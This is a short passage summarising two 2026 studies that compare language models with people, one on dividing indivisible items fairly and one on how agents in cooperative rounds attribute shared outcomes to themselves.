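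All three models are now old, but two studies from 2026 also found differences between language models and people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad set of models with people on dividing scarce items that can't be split. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness requirements than people did, yet they also behaved more selfishly. Their judgments changed with how the researchers presented the information, and fine-tuning on current datasets did not easily make those judgments match people's.

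*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) examined how much of a joint outcome each member of a pair attributed to themselves. Among people, this depended more on their position relative to their partner when a round ended in capture than when it ended in a harvest. Among language-model agents, it depended less on position after a capture than after a harvest.
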